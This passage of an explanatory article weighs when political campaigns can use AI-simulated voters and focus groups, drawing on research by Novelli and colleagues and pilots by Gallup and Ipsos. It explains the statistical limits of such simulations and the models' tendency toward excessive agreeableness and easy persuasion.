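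If the model is 12 points too high for everyone, the second term removes all 12. Any further gain depends on how well the predictions track individuals' answers. With the best weighting and a very large set of predictions, *n* respondents give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *r*²) respondents would without predictions, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.7 would make 1,000 respondents equivalent to about 1,960. At 0.2, the average in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they would be equivalent to 1,042, so the gain is modest unless the model predicts answers much better than those twins did.

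### When a party may use a simulated focus group

Personas might do better in focus groups than in polls, because a focus group is a discussion among a few people, typically six to ten, and nobody should use it to estimate what share of the electorate holds a view. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fake Plastic Voters* that whether personas do better depends first on what the party wants from the group.

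A campaign that wants to find out how voters form their views and justify them to one another needs to study real people, even when the stakes are low. Models tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. The paper cites an experiment in which simulated groups soon ran out of new opinions and kept repeating old ones. Real groups also convey a good deal through silences and tone of voice.

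If the party wants help with a bounded decision, simulation is acceptable for comparing many versions of a message, for trying out attacks or changed circumstances, and for checking which assumptions affect the result. The stakes then determine how closely the personas must be tied to real voters:

| Stakes | Least that Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Personas from a prompt, or personas based on voter data |
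| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas based on voter data, preferably corrected by a quick check with people |
| Paid advertising or targeting of voters | The same with a compulsory human check, and real groups or experiments before anything runs |

After a scandal or a change of leader, the party should return to live focus groups, because personas calibrated to the past may no longer apply. Three uses are ruled out however accurate the method is: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, working out how to discourage people from voting, and refining disinformation.

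The paper also discusses risks to the party itself. Factions could keep commissioning simulations until one gives the answer they want, so the team that orders a simulation shouldn't be the one that interprets it. A party that stops listening to real groups may also lose the ability to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm, and it can't recover that skill in the middle of a campaign.

These are arguments rather than results, since nobody has tested whether parties that follow the rules make better decisions. The paper's invented example shows a weakness. A party simulates reactions to three messages. Message A does best, B comes second and C attracts little interest, so the party tests only A and B on real swing voters, who respond most strongly to B. The real voters reversed the simulation's ranking, which the example presents as the system working. But if they would have liked C best, the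 party would never have found out. Choosing between messages requires an estimate of prevalence, or roughly how many people like each one, and the model is no better at estimating this when the stakes are low.

### Why brainstorming is a better use

The practitioners' case for simulation is strongest before any choice is made. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a sceptical article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Porter (2026) concedes that simulation appeals to a campaign manager who wants to know, on the morning after a debate, what undecided voters think. A real study takes time and money the campaign may not have, while a simulation gives some answer within minutes.

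Several research firms see a role for simulated respondents in the early stages of research. Gallup is testing Simile's method with agents based on interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. It sees potential in using them to suggest hypotheses and try out survey questions, but it won't use simulated answers for its published estimates of public opinion, according to Marlar and Ritter in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. In *Marginal Moments*, on AI personas in a British general election, Ipsos also expects the personas to add most value in early creative work.

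Such work depends more on finding the full range of objections than on estimating how common each one is. Suppose a council is drafting a leaflet about the car ban and asks a set of personas what is wrong with the draft. One objects that it doesn't explain how a carer can reach a disabled relative. The council can check the leaflet, confirm this and add a sentence, without knowing whether 1% or 20% of residents share the objection. Missing an objection that residents have is a worse error than raising one that no resident shares, which only wastes a few minutes.

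Models have trouble producing those objections when they are hostile. Hagner told Silver Bulletin that early experiments couldn't get synthetic respondents to be as racist, sexist or simply negative as human ones. Similarly, Spangher and colleagues found that models mostly proposed amendments to regulations, while people often just opposed the regulations. The Ipsos personas were also easily persuaded. After reading statements from local candidates, four in five preferred a candidate from a party they hadn't previously favoured. Real voters are surely harder to win over. A campaign can use personas to find weaknesses in a leaflet, but it shouldn't assume there are none just because the personas didn't raise any.
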